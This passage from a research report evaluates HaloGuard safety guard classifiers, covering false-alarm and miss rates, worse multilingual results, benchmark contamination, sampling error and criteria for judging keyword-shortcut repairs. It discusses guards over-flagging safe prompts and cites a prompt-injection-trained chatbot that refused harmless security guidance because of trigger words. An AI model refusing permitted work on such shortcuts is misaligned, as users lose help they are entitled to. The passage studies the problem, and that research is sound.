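The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two inconsistent pairs of figures for the larger version, 3.5% and 9.6% in one place and 4.7% and 7.7% in another.

The developers also reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and judged that wrong benchmark labels caused 51.5% of them. By their count, wrong labels explained 77% of the missed harmful prompts but only 3% of the false alarms. With the labels corrected, the smaller guard flagged 3.2% of safe prompts and missed 3.1% of harmful ones, with an F1 of 95.3%. The larger guard flagged 2.6% and missed 3.4%, with an F1 of 95.9%. These figures probably overstate the guards' accuracy, because the developers judged the labels by their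 own policy.

Results in other languages were much worse. In the next table, each cell gives the smaller guard's result first.

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1%, 16.1% | 0.3%, 0.3% | 87.1%, 90.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5%, 17.6% | 1.4%, 1.9% | 86.4%, 88.6% |
| Indic | 68.5%, 60.7% | 5.8%, 9.3% | 66.2%, 67.0% |
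| Arabic-script | 22.9%, 17.8% | 2.0%, 2.6% | 85.9%, 88.2% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2%, 12.7% | 1.0%, 1.3% | 89.8%, 91.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7%, 52.6% | 8.7%, 12.0% | 66.6%, 68.4% |
| Average | 23.9%, 19.2% | 1.9%, 2.5% | 86.1%, 88.0% |

Even in English, the smaller guard flagged 22.1% of safe prompts here, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test in 17 languages, the two guards had F1 scores of 86.1% and 88.0%. PolyGuard's own models scored 83.8%, 86.0% and 87.1%.

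These results show that a guard trained partly on pairs can be very good in English, but not how much the pairs contributed, because HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its base model and in the amount and variety of its training data. A fair test would be to train the same model twice, once with the twins and once with the same number of unpaired harmless prompts. XSTest would not be an independent test for HaloGuard, because its training sources include about 21,000 records based on XSTest. They also include almost 50,000 from WildGuard, which may have improved its results on WildGuardTest.

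Paired training could also teach a new shortcut. If harmless twins usually sound scholarly, a guard might learn that scholarly language is safe. *The Autonomy Tax* gives an example from chatbots trained to resist prompt injection. To reduce refusals, the training used preference pairs in which harmless security documents were labelled as safe. The resulting model accepted instructions to "override timeout settings" but refused guidance on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". It had learned to react to trigger words combined with security vocabulary. The matched pairs in the trial should therefore have different writers and topics from the training pairs.

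### Sampling error

Small test sets can make a repair look better or worse than it is. Suppose a guard wrongly flags ten of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, or 4%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest, or 12 of 250 safe prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 8.2%. The later version from Islam and colleagues flagged 10, or 4%, with an interval of about 2.2% to 7.2%. A difference of two prompts is not evidence of a real improvement. With 2,500 safe prompts, a rate of 4% would have an interval of 3.3% to 4.8%.

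Testing both versions of a guard on the same prompts gives more information, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where they disagree. Suppose an edit reduces false alarms from 20 to 10 out of 250. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates, 5.2% to 12.0% and 2.2% to 7.2%, overlap. But if the edit corrected 12 errors and introduced two, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence of improvement. If it corrected all 20 and introduced ten, the p-value is about 0.10, although the totals are the same.

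Prompts built from one template are not independent, so 50 versions of "How do I kill a process?" provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated questions. He et al. handled a similar problem by resampling by patient instead of by X-ray, and the trial could resample by template.

If you test many edits in many ways, some results will look good by chance. On the face photographs, conditional erasure seemed to reduce one kind of accuracy loss for all four networks, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039. After correction for twelve tests, none of the p-values was below 0.05.

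### Results that would count as success or failure

The experimenters should fix their criteria before they see the test results. The numbers below are examples of a fairly strict standard.

| Test | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced, intent kept | Verdict changes at most one percentage point more often than after a neutral replacement | Word affects the verdict as much as before, or now counts as evidence of safety |
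| Word kept, intent changed | Both verdicts correct at least as often as before | Both verdicts correct less often |
| Recall with 5% of safe prompts flagged | Higher than for the original guard and every simpler repair | No higher than for the original guard |
| Harmful prompts without listed words | Recall at least as high as before | Recall falls by more than two points |
| Worst-group accuracy | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
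| New words, languages and datasets | At least half of the improvement remains | Improvement limited to the listed words or familiar datasets |
| Clean guard | Accuracy falls by less than one point | Accuracy falls by more than five points |
| Further training | Shortcut returns no faster than a clean guard learns it | Shortcut returns faster |

The probes have no pass mark. If they can still detect the keyword but the guard passes the other tests, the guard has stopped relying on the word without losing the information, which is a good result. If the probes can no longer detect the keyword and recall collapses, the erasure has worked as designed but ruined the guard.

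Results between these thresholds would be inconclusive. If the repair failed only after further training, developers would have to repeat it whenever they update the guard. If conditional erasure passed every other test but paired training matched its recall, erasure would still be useful to engineers who can't retrain the guard, but those who can would have little reason to choose it.
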